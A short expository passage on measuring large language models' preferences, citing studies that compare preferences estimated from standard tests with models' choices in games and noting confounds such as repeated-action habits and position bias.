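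The fitted preferences could still be related to some behavior, since a preference might affect what a model recommends without affecting how well it writes. Zhou and Ackerman describe a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which preferences matched models' donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

Other methods of measuring preferences have similar limits. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared models' responses on 15 standard economic and psychological tests with their behavior in three games where a player's own payoff could conflict with the interests of others or the environment. The study gave the models 24 profiles of what to value. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict choices in the games, but a model of behavior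 fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others.

Their approach addresses a similar problem without using Thurstone's method. It estimates preferences together with other influences on choice, such as limited planning, a tendency to repeat the last action, and occasional choices unrelated to value. If these influences were left out, a habit of repeating actions could look like a preference for the results of those actions. Similarly, a habit of choosing "A" can look like indifference when a utility model has no term for position.
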